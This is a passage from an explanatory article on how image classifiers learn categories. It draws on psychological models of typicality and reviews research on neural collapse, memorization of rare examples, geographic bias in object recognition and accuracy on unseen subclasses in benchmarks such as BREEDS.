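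The models give different results for exaggerated members. A bird with a value of +2 on every property would have twice the robin's coordinate, so it would be the most typical bird under Saxe and colleagues' definition, even though it would be farther from the average bird than the penguin is. In this respect, their measure behaves like a decision-bound model.

The prototype in Saxe and colleagues' theory is the set of weights $u_m$, which is an average of all the items' properties, weighted by typicality. Fish count negatively in this average, so the prototype summarizes what distinguishes birds from fish rather than describing the average bird. This agrees with Rosch and Mervis's finding that typical items have more in common with their own category and less in common with other categories.

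The theory applies only loosely to image classifiers. It matches human behaviour only qualitatively, its network learns properties rather than labels, and it assumes that the inputs don't resemble one another. If the network had to output only "bird" or "fish", a robin and a penguin would have the same correct output and would get the same coordinate. Any differences in typicality in a network trained only on labels must therefore come from resemblances among the pictures.

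### Neural collapse

Late in training, a classifier removes most of the differences among training pictures with the same label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured this in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, using three families of image network and seven datasets and training 480 networks in all. As is common, they kept training long after the networks could label almost every training picture correctly.

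During this late phase, the features of each class's training pictures kept moving closer to their average. The class averages spread out until they were about equally far from the overall average $\mu_G$ and as far apart as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two of them, measured from $\mu_G$, approaches $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes. That limit corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand.

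Meanwhile, the last layer's weights for each label came to point towards that label's average. When they do, the label with the highest logit is the one with the nearest average. The squared length of the picture's features cancels when we compare the distances, as in Battleday and colleagues' comparison of two prototypes. The class averages are by then also equally far from $\mu_G$, so which one is nearest to a picture depends only on their directions, which the last layer's weights share. A decision-bound model and a prototype model then give the same label for every picture. Papyan and colleagues checked this on test pictures and found that the network's label differed from that of the nearest class average less and less often as training continued.

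They also argued that collapse makes networks generalize better, but their accuracy figures offer only modest support. The median gain in test accuracy was 0.35 percentage points from when a network first fitted its training pictures to the end of training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, one of the three networks improved and the other two got worse, with the largest drop from 65.0% to 62.4%. Neural collapse also does not occur in every network. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), later research has linked it to networks with more weights than the data require, to the measure of error used in training, and to the way training adjusts the weights.

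In a fully collapsed network, a training photograph of a robin and one of a penguin would have the same features and the same logits, so the network's scores for its training pictures would not vary with typicality. Lake and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on new pictures.

### New pictures do not collapse

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) distinguished collapse on training pictures from collapse on new ones. They argue that complete collapse on new pictures is implausible because it would have to happen whatever the size of the training set. Even a network trained on only ten pictures would then place every new picture at its category's average and label it as accurately as possible.

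In experiments whose results agreed with the argument, they trained networks on five image datasets and continued after the networks stopped making errors on the training pictures. The features of the training pictures usually came close to collapsing, but those of the test pictures always stayed much more spread out. With more training pictures, the spread among test pictures shrank but didn't disappear.

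Training affects the features of a new picture only indirectly, through shared weights that are adjusted in response to errors on the training pictures. A new photograph of a robin resembles many training photographs, so its features will probably land near theirs. An unusual penguin has fewer close matches, and its features may fall between two category averages or nearer to the wrong one. If they are nearer to the wrong one, choosing the nearest average gives a clear but wrong answer. The link with typicality is an inference, since Hui and colleagues measured the spread of features over all test pictures together.

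Collapse can also discard differences between subclasses. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals (birds, cats, frogs and horses) from objects (airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks). They saved it at several points in training and retrained each saved version to tell all eight kinds apart. Versions whose training features had collapsed more were less accurate after retraining. The problem may be greater for a broad label such as "bird" than for ImageNet's narrow classes, which contain fewer differences to lose.

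### Why a network fits rare members

Large networks fit nearly all of their training pictures, including mislabelled ones, even though a network that only averaged common members could ignore a few odd ones and score almost as well in training. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why fitting nearly all the training examples may be necessary for good accuracy.

Feldman treats each category as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will therefore contain only one picture from some subpopulations. If the network doesn't fit that picture, it will probably mislabel other members of the same subpopulation.

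When a training set contains only one picture of a kind, there is no way to tell from that picture whether fitting it will help a network label new ones. The picture may come from a subpopulation that makes up about one in $n$ pictures, where $n$ is the size of the training set, in which case similar pictures will probably appear again. It may instead be an outlier that will never recur, or it may have the wrong label. A network that doesn't fit such outliers will also fail to fit useful rare members.

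Feldman's theorem puts a price on each such picture that the network gets wrong:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[k]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[k]$ is the expected number of pictures that are the only one from their subpopulation and that the trained network mislabels. The price $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

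$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. In one of Feldman's examples, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training pictures, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the pictures are then the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Ignoring all of them would add about 7 percentage points to the error rate. The lowest possible error in the example, with ten equally common labels, is about 15%.

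The argument depends on the assumption that a network can't label a subpopulation well until it has seen a member. This may be false for penguins if the network has already learned that feathers and beaks indicate birds, in which case it would have nothing to memorize. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorizing can also reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. It describes later theory that reaches Feldman's conclusion in a different way, but says it's unclear how well such results apply to more typical datasets.

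### Measuring memorization

Feldman defines memorization by what happens when a picture is missing from the training data. For picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$ in a training set $S$, it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } x_i \mid \text{trained on } S) - P(\text{correct on } x_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } x_i)$$

If networks whose training data includes a certain penguin photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, its memorization value is the difference, 0.75. A typical robin photograph would have a value near zero, since networks can learn to label it correctly from other robins. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is the change in how often networks label the test picture correctly when the training picture is included.

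Computing these values directly would mean retraining millions of networks, even for a dataset of only 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed far fewer networks because they trained each one on a random 70% of the data and reused it to study every picture. Of the 2,000 networks they trained on ImageNet, about 1,400 had seen any given picture and about 600 had not, so they could compare the two groups. They did the same with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes.

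About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorized pictures were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled or showed almost nothing recognizable.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of pictures from the same class in which a memorized training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

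| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test pictures | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The pictures in most pairs looked alike. Those with the strongest influences were often near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, which has little to do with learning about rare members. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and those pairs were usually similar pictures from different sources.

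For CIFAR-100, the researchers also removed all the training pictures in these pairs at once. Accuracy on the paired test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the rest hardly changed. Some drop was to be expected because the researchers had chosen the paired test pictures for their dependence on the removed ones. The small effect on the other test pictures is more informative because it suggests that memorizing a rare picture helps with its close relatives and little else, much as adding one exemplar would in an exemplar model.

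The method probably misses many cases where a network relies on a small group of similar pictures. If a training set has five pictures of penguins, removing one leaves four, so the influence of each may look small. However, *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, stresses that not every memorized picture has a noticeable effect on a test picture. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples may also help a network handle new combinations of their features.

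### From regular to exceptional

If networks treat common and rare members differently, it should be possible to rank a category's members by how well the rest of the data support them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, did this with a consistency score. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, they measured how often networks that hadn't seen the picture labelled it correctly, and averaged the result over training sets of different sizes $n$:

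$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_n\left[P(\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained on } n \text{ other pictures})\right]$$

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers trained 2,000 networks at each of several training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the training data. A picture's score reflects how often networks label it correctly without having trained on it. A picture with many similar neighbours, such as an ordinary chair, gets a high score because even a small training set includes some of them. A throne made of swords scores low because few other chairs look like it. The score is closely related to memorization. Networks fit nearly all their training pictures, so a picture they seldom get right without training on it must have a high memorization value.

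For some of the lowest-scoring pictures, accuracy stayed below chance even when the networks were trained on 90% of the data. Training on additional regular members made the networks more likely to choose the wrong label. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who learn the rule for regular past tenses and then say "goed". Saxe and colleagues' network made a similar error when it predicted that salmon can fly, but further training corrected this because the salmon was in the training data.

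Networks also learned regular members fastest. The probability that a network gave to the correct label, averaged over training, had a rank correlation of up to about 0.9 with the consistency score. Distance in feature space predicted the score less reliably, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured distance.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that people would find the picture atypical. The lowest-ranked pictures included a fallen bottle and a burning forest, but also ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. When Jiang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pictures from a training set of house-number photographs, accuracy improved at first, apparently because most of these pictures had wrong labels. Once they had removed about 10,000, further removals reduced accuracy, as they increasingly took out rare but correctly labelled pictures.

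*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) compares five ways of ranking pictures, including by average confidence, by agreement among different networks, and by how much a picture has to change before the network changes its label. The five rankings were strongly correlated. The researchers then showed 400 people groups of nine pictures from one class and asked them to pick either the best or the worst example. Their choices tended to match all five rankings. For handwritten digits, 25% of the pictures chosen as worst were in the bottom tenth of the ranking by how easily the label changes, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

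People agreed much more about bad examples than about good ones. When 50 people saw the same groups of pictures, their agreement was 80% on the worst picture but only 27% on the best, with 11% expected by chance. The match between networks and people may therefore depend largely on bad examples, where wrong labels and unclear pictures are easy to spot.

The rankings also differed for some pictures that the networks had memorized. These pictures were labelled "shirt" but looked like dresses or shorts. Networks trained on them gave "shirt" a high probability, while other measures placed them among the outliers. Carlini and colleagues call them memorized exceptions. High confidence on a training picture can therefore mean either that the picture is a typical member or that the network has memorized it.

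### Which model describes which part

Prototypes and memorized pictures would be hard to combine if a network's features were fixed. In the earlier example with penguins and sea mammals on one axis, the prototype model mislabelled even the penguin in its own training data, because the penguin lay far from the average bird. But a network can change its features until the penguin lies near the other birds.

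Feldman and Zhang found evidence that a network's earlier layers do most of the memorizing. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random 70% subsets. Only 38 training pictures then had a memorization value of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed features had already placed unusual pictures close to others with the same label, so a new last layer could label them correctly without being trained on them.

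The last layer of a fully trained classifier therefore seems to choose a label as the prototype model describes, by picking the class with the nearest average. The decision-bound model gives the same label but describes the size of the logit better, because the logit keeps growing as features move past the average, away from the other classes. The exemplar model describes an effect of the earlier layers, where a single training picture can determine how the network labels similar new ones. Training on that picture changes the weights so that they give similar pictures similar features. The network doesn't store the picture or compare new ones with it, as people do in Nosofsky's model.

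This division of labour is inferred from separate experiments, and neither Papyan and colleagues nor Feldman and Zhang fitted the psychological models to individual layers. It also applies best to image classifiers that go through their training data many times. Hui and colleagues point out that networks trained on huge collections of web text often process each item less than once on average, so they need not fit their training data closely enough to collapse.

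In a classifier that collapses, one training photograph of a penguin may bring a second penguin's features close to the average bird's. If the training data contain no penguins, a penguin's position depends on the features the network learned from other animals.

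## How networks label members of an unseen subclass

A classifier trained on songbirds, hawks and ducks must assign some label to the first penguin it sees. Under the similarity hypothesis, it labels the penguin "bird" only if the penguin resembles the training birds more than it resembles members of other categories. Under the whole-category hypothesis, it labels penguins as reliably as hawks because training on three kinds of bird has taught it to recognize birds in general.

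The psychological models described earlier turn the similarity hypothesis into numbers. Let $a$ be the distance from a picture to the nearest trained subclass of birds and $b$ the distance to the nearest rival, such as seals. If similarity falls exponentially with distance and only these two neighbours matter, then

$$P(\text{bird}) = \frac{e^{-a}}{e^{-a}+e^{-b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,a-b}}$$

For an animal 5 units from the seals, the probability of "bird" is 95% if the trained birds are 2 units away, 73% if they are 4 units away and 27% if they are 6 units away. Moving the seals closer has the same effect as moving the birds away. The similarity hypothesis therefore predicts that accuracy on an unseen subclass falls as the subclass gets farther from the nearest trained subclass or closer to a rival category, while the whole-category hypothesis predicts that accuracy stays flat.

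For this test to be fair, the baseline should be a network trained on the unseen subclass, because some subclasses are hard to recognize even after training. The distances also need to be measured independently of the network being tested, because a network whose features give enough weight to feathers could label penguins as birds by similarity and still apply the label to the whole category.

### How far people extend a category

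In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) derived his exponential curve from a simple assumption about what a learner doesn't know. Suppose an animal eats one worm and finds it good. Other good worms occupy some region around this one in the space of possible worms, but the animal doesn't know the region's size or position.

On a single axis, the region is an interval of length $s$ that contains the first worm. If every position of the interval is equally likely, it also contains a second worm at distance $d$ with probability $1-d/s$, or zero if $d$ is larger than $s$. Averaging over the possible lengths gives

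$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)ds$$

If the length $s$ of a region has the distribution $p(s)=\mu^2 s\,e^{-\mu s}$, generalization at distance $d$ is exactly $e^{-\mu d}$, and other plausible distributions of length give similar curves. Generalization falls with distance because fewer of the possible regions extend to more distant points.

The curve describes a learner with one example. Shepard and Kannappan add that as the learner finds out which other items belong and which don't, generalization should move towards the true probabilities. The two hypotheses could describe early and late stages of learning. But a learner can learn the true probabilities only where it has examples, and a network trained without penguins has none in the part of the space where penguins fall.

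A simple network can generalize in an approximately exponential way without reasoning about regions. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* derives such a curve from a network that represents each item by its features and by every pair of features. If items have four features, two identical items share 4 features and 6 pairs, or 10 elements in all. Items that match on three features share 6 elements, those that match on two share 3, and those that match on one share 1. The overlap drops steeply, then levels off, much like Shepard's curve.

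Learners usually have several examples, and the examples may be alike or varied. Osherson and colleagues' similarity-coverage model, published in 1990 alongside their arguments about robins and penguins, takes both similarity and variety into account. Suppose a property holds for the kinds $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and someone concludes that it also holds for the kind $c$. Let $G$ be the narrowest category that contains all of them. The strength of the argument is

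$$\alpha \max_i \text{sim}(p_i,c) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_i \text{sim}(p_i,g)$$

The first term is the conclusion's similarity to the closest known kind. The second, called coverage, is the average similarity between each kind in $G$ and its closest known kind. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

Take five kinds of bird with these invented similarities.

| | Songbird | Hawk | Duck | Ostrich | Penguin |
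|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to songbirds | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Similarity to hawks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Similarity to penguins | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

If songbirds and hawks are known to have a property, the coverage of birds is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 5, or 0.60. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the argument that ducks also have the property has a strength of 0.55, and the same argument for penguins has a strength of 0.40. If the known kinds are songbirds and penguins instead, the strength for ducks rises to 0.60 because coverage rises to 0.70, although ducks are no closer to the nearest known kind.

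The two hypotheses correspond to the extreme values of the weight $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 1, only distance from the nearest known kind matters. When $\alpha$ is 0, the argument is equally strong for every kind of bird. This is the flat line of the whole-category hypothesis, and its height depends on how varied the examples are. People seem to fall between these extremes, but they already know the category "bird" when they judge such arguments. A network that is still learning the label does not yet have a $G$ to average over.

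Athanassios Protopapas simulated these judgements with a small network that learns facts about categories. The simulations covered ten patterns in people's judgements, including the tendency to draw stronger conclusions from more varied examples, and supported most of the predictions. This suggests that, at least in a small network, varied examples can strengthen generalization without an explicit coverage calculation.

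Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, explain why the spread of examples should matter. They extend Shepard's theory to several examples and assume that these are a random sample of the category. If a category $h$ contains $|h|$ possible items, the probability of drawing a particular set $X$ of $n$ examples from it is

$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

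A small category that contains all the examples is therefore more probable than a large one, and increasingly so as examples accumulate. If a word meant any bird, it would be a coincidence for its first three examples all to be songbirds. Suppose songbirds make up half of all birds, and a learner initially considers the meanings "songbird" and "bird" equally likely. After three songbirds, "songbird" is eight times as probable as "bird". A single duck among the examples would rule out "songbird".

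The same principle works on a continuous scale. One of Tenenbaum and Griffiths's examples is a doctor who wants to know which hormone levels are healthy and has measured some healthy patients. If the doctor starts with no preference about where the healthy range lies and gives a range of length $s$ a prior weight of $1/s$, then a level at distance $d$ beyond the highest measurement is also healthy with probability

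$$P = \left(\frac{r}{r+d}\right)^{n-1}$$

where $r$ is the difference between the highest and lowest of the $n$ measurements. With levels of 58, 60 and 62, the probability 10 points above the top is 8%. With levels of 50, 60 and 70, it is 44%. Three more patients between 50 and 70 would lower it to 13%, because a wider healthy range would probably have produced a measurement outside this one by then.

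Each extra songbird an exemplar model stores makes it more likely to label a penguin "bird", if the rival categories stay the same. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that Nosofsky's model of categorization and Tenenbaum and Griffiths's model of generalization make qualitatively different predictions.

Both theories of how people generalize from varied examples suggest that a few photographs of ostriches may help a network label penguins as birds more than another thousand photographs of songbirds would. This isn't guaranteed, because standard training doesn't explicitly compare the sizes of possible categories.

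### Soap that looks like cheese

Household objects vary more around the world than they do in the usual training photographs. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were the February 2019 versions of commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM. The sixth was a ResNet-101 trained only on public data.

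The test used 117 kinds of object, such as soap, spices and toothbrushes. Each system gave its five best labels, and human raters decided whether any of them matched the object. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for objects from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for objects from homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems showed the same pattern across incomes.

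For example, five of the services labelled soap from a home in Nepal as food, such as bread, cheese or cake. One of them recognized a soap dispenser in a British bathroom. The similarity hypothesis can explain this, because a bare bar might well lie closer to cheese if bottles and dispensers dominated the training photographs of soap. DeVries and colleagues also showed that ImageNet and two other public collections contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Web searches with English words add to the problem, since searching for "wedding" or "spices" in Hindi brings up quite different pictures.

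The accuracy gap doesn't rule out the whole-category hypothesis. Nobody outside the companies knew which photographs the commercial systems had trained on. Bars of soap may have been rare in those photographs rather than absent, as bed pillows may have been in the ImageNet photographs used to train OverFeat. The objects' surroundings also differed, and a toothbrush is probably harder to recognize outside a bathroom, even for a network that has learned what toothbrushes look like. A dark or cluttered photograph could lower accuracy under either hypothesis.

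One way to separate these causes is to record how each photograph is unusual. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three prototypical images of each class. They noted differences in pose, size, style and type, and whether something hid part of the object. Researchers can use these notes to distinguish an unfamiliar kind of object from a familiar kind in an awkward position, although differing from three prototypical images isn't the same as differing from a network's training data.

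Whether some apparent errors are really errors also depends on what the label was meant to cover. DeVries and colleagues note that Dollar Street sometimes labels objects by their use, so that "refrigerator" can mean a pot for keeping things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives each photograph both a description of the object's function and a standard name for the object. For example, a straw mat labeled "bed" is described as an "object used for sleeping" and named a "straw mat". A network that labels it "mat" has failed to extend "bed" to a new subclass only if "bed" is meant to cover everything people sleep on; if it means a piece of furniture, the network is right.

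### When a subclass has only a broad label

Training data can include a subclass without naming it. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, give the example of merging two collections of ship photographs. One labels container ships by type, while the other labels everything "cargo ship", including bulk carriers. A network trained on the merged collection sees bulk carriers labeled only as "cargo ship". Mohammad and Younis call such classes novel, although the training data includes photographs of them.

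A hierarchical classifier, which can answer at different levels of detail, should label a bulk carrier "cargo ship". Standard training gives it no reason to do so. If $Q$ is the total probability that the classifier gives to all types of cargo ship, the penalty for a photograph with the broad label is

$$-\log Q$$

This penalty is the same whether the classifier divides $Q$ evenly among the types or gives nearly all of it to "container ship". Each photograph with the broad label also raises the logit of each type in proportion to the probability that type already has. If a classifier gives 0.5 to "container ship" and 0.1 to "bulk carrier", the first logit rises five times as much as the second. Only container ships have photographs with their own label, so "container ship" becomes more probable than the other types early in training and then gains most of the probability.

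Mohammad and Younis tested this on five datasets that they arranged into hierarchies. In each group of two or more classes, they gave one class only the broad label. They also replaced 90% of the other training labels with broad ones. All the classifiers used features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. For photographs of the classes without their own label, the table gives the range of results across seven existing hierarchical classifiers and the results of the researchers' method, Arbor.

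| Dataset | Existing classifiers: correct broad label | Existing classifiers: a specific label | Arbor: correct broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 6–14% | 70–84% | 85% |
| CUB (birds) | 10–17% | 82–88% | 76% |
| Aircraft | 6–17% | 74–83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17–81% | 12–75% | 80% |
| iNaturalist-2019 (species) | 28–35% | 61–70% | 68% |

On Cars, CUB and Aircraft, the seven existing classifiers gave the correct broad label to at most 17% of these photographs and a specific label to 70–88%. Most of the specific labels presumably named known siblings of the unseen subclass. The remaining answers were too broad or named the wrong group.

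The figures for CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist are higher, but the 81% on CIFAR-100 depends heavily on which classes the researchers left unnamed. It came from a single classifier, whose score fell to 51% when they chose those classes at random instead of taking the first in each list. All the figures also depend on the threshold at which a classifier gives a broad answer instead of a specific one. Mohammad and Younis set this threshold so that answers to photographs with specific labels were, on average, 90% as specific as possible.

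Arbor reduces the error by giving each affected group an extra "some other type" option. A separate part of the classifier estimates how much of the group's probability to assign to that option, taking into account how often the known types also have only the broad label. The drawback is that, on each of the four smaller datasets, Arbor gives the exact class for photographs of known types 5 to 17 percentage points less often than the best existing classifier for that dataset.

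Arbor's advantage also depends on why the specific labels are missing. When the researchers used photographs that the iNaturalist community had been able to identify only to genus, Arbor gave the correct genus for 48–49% of photographs of unnamed species, compared with 18% to 50% for the existing classifiers. Arbor assumes that missing labels depend only on the class, but people may fail to identify a species because the photograph is hard.

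Calling a bulk carrier a container ship is an over-specific error. The answer still implies "cargo ship", so it gets the broad category right. The low percentages therefore don't measure how often a network fails to extend a label to an unfamiliar subclass, and they fit both hypotheses. A network could have learned exactly what cargo ships have in common and still make this error, because the training penalty doesn't depend on how the network divides the probability among types.

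One of Mohammad and Younis's further experiments does bear on the role of rival categories. They kept two labelled photographs of one class and varied how many its siblings had. Arbor labels a picture largely by its distance from each class's prototype, and a prototype based on two photographs is less accurate than one based on twenty. For a picture of class $b$ and a sibling $a$, with $n_b$ and $n_a$ labelled photographs, the researchers show that in a simplified model the expected difference between the squared distances to the two prototypes is

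$$\mathbb{E}[E_a-E_b] = \Delta - v\left(\frac{1}{n_b}-\frac{1}{n_a}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the squared distance between the true class averages, and $v$ is the variation among photographs of the same class. A positive difference favours the correct class. With invented values of 10 for $\Delta$ and 24 for $v$, the difference is 10 when both classes have two photographs, but −0.8 when the sibling has twenty.

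When one class had only two labelled photographs and its siblings kept all of theirs, Arbor assigned 65% of that class's test pictures to a sibling on Cars and 89% on Aircraft. When the siblings also had only two, the shares were 26% and 41%. The test pictures resembled their own class no less when the siblings had more photographs, so that resemblance can't explain the difference. Networks that retrain every layer can memorize rare members, but DINOv2's features stayed fixed here. A system with fixed features can assign members of a subclass with few labels to a sibling with many, even if the sibling is no more similar to that subclass.

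### Unseen subclasses in BREEDS

The BREEDS benchmark lets researchers control what a network has seen by holding back some subclasses of each broad label for the test. In one task, a network learns "dwelling" from palaces and monasteries and must then label mobile homes and yurts. Because Santurkar and colleagues split the subclasses at random, the unseen ones should be no harder on average than the seen ones.

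The table shows results for ResNet-50. The last column gives its accuracy on unseen subclasses after the researchers retrained only its last layer on labelled photographs of those subclasses.

| Task | Trained subclasses per label | New photos of seen subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad labels, such as "bird" | 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
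| 30 narrower labels, such as "fruit" | 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| 17 living things, such as "bear" | 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| 26 objects, such as "fence" | 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points on unseen subclasses, which contradicts the simple whole-category hypothesis. If the networks had learned what the labels were meant to cover, accuracy should have stayed about the same. But the networks still did far better than chance. In the task with 26 labels, ResNet-50 was right 42% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing, even though it was trained on only two kinds of each object.

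The drop alone doesn't establish the similarity hypothesis, because a network could also fail on yurts if it had learned a definite but wrong rule, such as "has stone walls", which need not depend on overall resemblance. The differences between tasks don't establish it either. ResNet-50 kept 68% of its accuracy in the task with ten trained subclasses per label and only 47% in the task with 26 object labels and two trained subclasses each, as we would expect if more varied training examples helped. But it kept 63% in the task with 17 living-thing labels, which also had two trained subclasses each. Santurkar and colleagues warn against such comparisons because the tasks differ in the breadth and number of their labels and in the amount of training data.

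People did much better than the networks on unseen subclasses. The researchers showed online workers 20 example photographs from each of two categories, without naming the categories, then asked them to sort 12 new photographs. The workers were only slightly less accurate on unseen subclasses than on seen ones, and for two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. DenseNet-121, the best network, had to choose between the same two categories. It was more accurate than the workers on seen subclasses but less accurate on unseen ones.

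This comparison shows that people can recognize the unseen photographs as members of the same categories. It doesn't show that people generalize better from the same examples, because the workers had known about birds and bears for most of their lives. They could notice that all 20 photographs showed birds even when the word "bird" was hidden.

More accurate networks also kept a larger share of their accuracy on unseen subclasses. The networks tested ranged from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, so the drops may well be smaller for current ones. Santurkar and colleagues also tried several changes to training, but none raised the retained share by more than a few percentage points. Hiding random patches of the training photographs helped slightly. Repainting the photographs in artistic styles, which encourages networks to rely on shape rather than texture, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen subclasses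 from 61.5% to 50.2% in the task with 13 labels. Texture may help a network extend some labels to new subclasses, since feathers, for instance, look much the same on many kinds of bird.

### Near and far subclasses

The most direct test of distance uses a variation of the same benchmark. Instead of splitting subclasses at random, Santurkar and colleagues made some splits in which seen and unseen subclasses were close together in the class hierarchy, and others in which they were far apart. They had arranged this hierarchy largely by visual appearance before training the networks, so its distances don't depend on what a particular network learned.

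Networks were about equally accurate on seen subclasses whichever split they trained on. On unseen subclasses, they were considerably less accurate when those subclasses were distantly related to the trained ones. The similarity hypothesis predicts this difference, but the whole-category hypothesis doesn't. This difference is better evidence than the overall drop because both splits use the same categories and labels, and only the relation between training and test subclasses changes.

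The result could still reflect either the test subclass's distance from the nearest trained subclass or how poorly the training examples as a whole cover it. A split that keeps all the distant relatives for the test also tends to leave a less varied training set. If a network learns "bird" only from water birds, songbirds are both far from the nearest trained bird and poorly covered by the training set. The two kinds of split don't separate these effects, which are distinct in Osherson and colleagues' model. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the diversity of the trained subclasses while keeping the nearest one equally close to the test subclass.

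The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of rival categories. In the task with 26 objects, a network learns "car" from racing cars and the Model T, and "truck" from fire engines and pickups. It then has to label an ambulance, which belongs under "car" but may look more like a fire engine. The similarity hypothesis predicts many errors here, and that the wrong answer will usually be "truck". Santurkar and colleagues report that accuracy varies widely between labels, but testing this prediction would require relating the errors on each unseen subclass to its nearest rival.

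Retraining only the last layer raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen kinds of living things from 58% to 86%. The features must already have contained much of the information needed to tell, say, an unseen kind of bear from an unseen kind of wolf. Some of the errors therefore arose because the original last layer wasn't using this information correctly. After retraining, networks also reached similar accuracy on near and far splits, so even the distant subclasses had useful features.

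This result doesn't show that the networks had learned the whole category. Finding the right weights for the last layer required labelled photographs of the missing subclasses, so those subclasses were no longer unseen. Networks trained on them from the start did even better. A network may therefore have features that separate penguins from seals while its last layer relies on other features that songbirds, hawks and ducks share.

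## Whether networks learn a rule for the whole category

ResNet-50's features could separate unseen kinds of bear from unseen kinds of wolf, yet the network mislabelled many of them. This might be a quirk of one benchmark, but there is also a general argument that networks will miss part of a category whenever its label covers more than the training data show:

1. The intended category includes members unlike the ones in the training data.
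2. The training labels fit both a narrow reading of the category, which leaves those members out, and a wide reading, which includes them.
3. When the labels fit both readings, the network's own bias settles which one it learns.
4. That bias favours similarity to the training data, which leads to the narrow reading.

Researchers have mostly tested the claim about similarity, with conflicting results. The rest of the argument is easier to accept, though it has exceptions.

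### What the labels leave open

The argument is weak for most of ImageNet's thousand classes because they are narrow labels such as "king penguin", whose members differ from one another much less than those of a broad label such as "bird".

As in the opening example, photographs of songbirds, hawks and ducks can't rule out a narrow reading of "bird" that excludes penguins. But a language model's training text almost certainly includes the statement that penguins are birds, which does rule it out. The problem therefore arises for a language model only when the category is new to it, which is why experimenters like nonsense labels.

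"Bias" here means everything except the training labels that affects what a network learns, including its design, its earlier training and the way training adjusts its weights. The claim that bias determines which rule a network learns is therefore nearly true by definition, though chance also plays a part. One training run might produce the wide reading of "bird" and the next the narrow one, so a bias is a tendency across many runs.

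A network can apply the label "bird" too narrowly whether it relies on similarity or on a rule. A rule about the wrong feature, such as spread wings, would miss penguins, while similarity can favour "bird" for a penguin if the feature space gives enough weight to feathers. So knowing whether a network uses one feature or many doesn't tell us whether it has learned the whole category, but it does make its mistakes easier to predict.

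### The green circle

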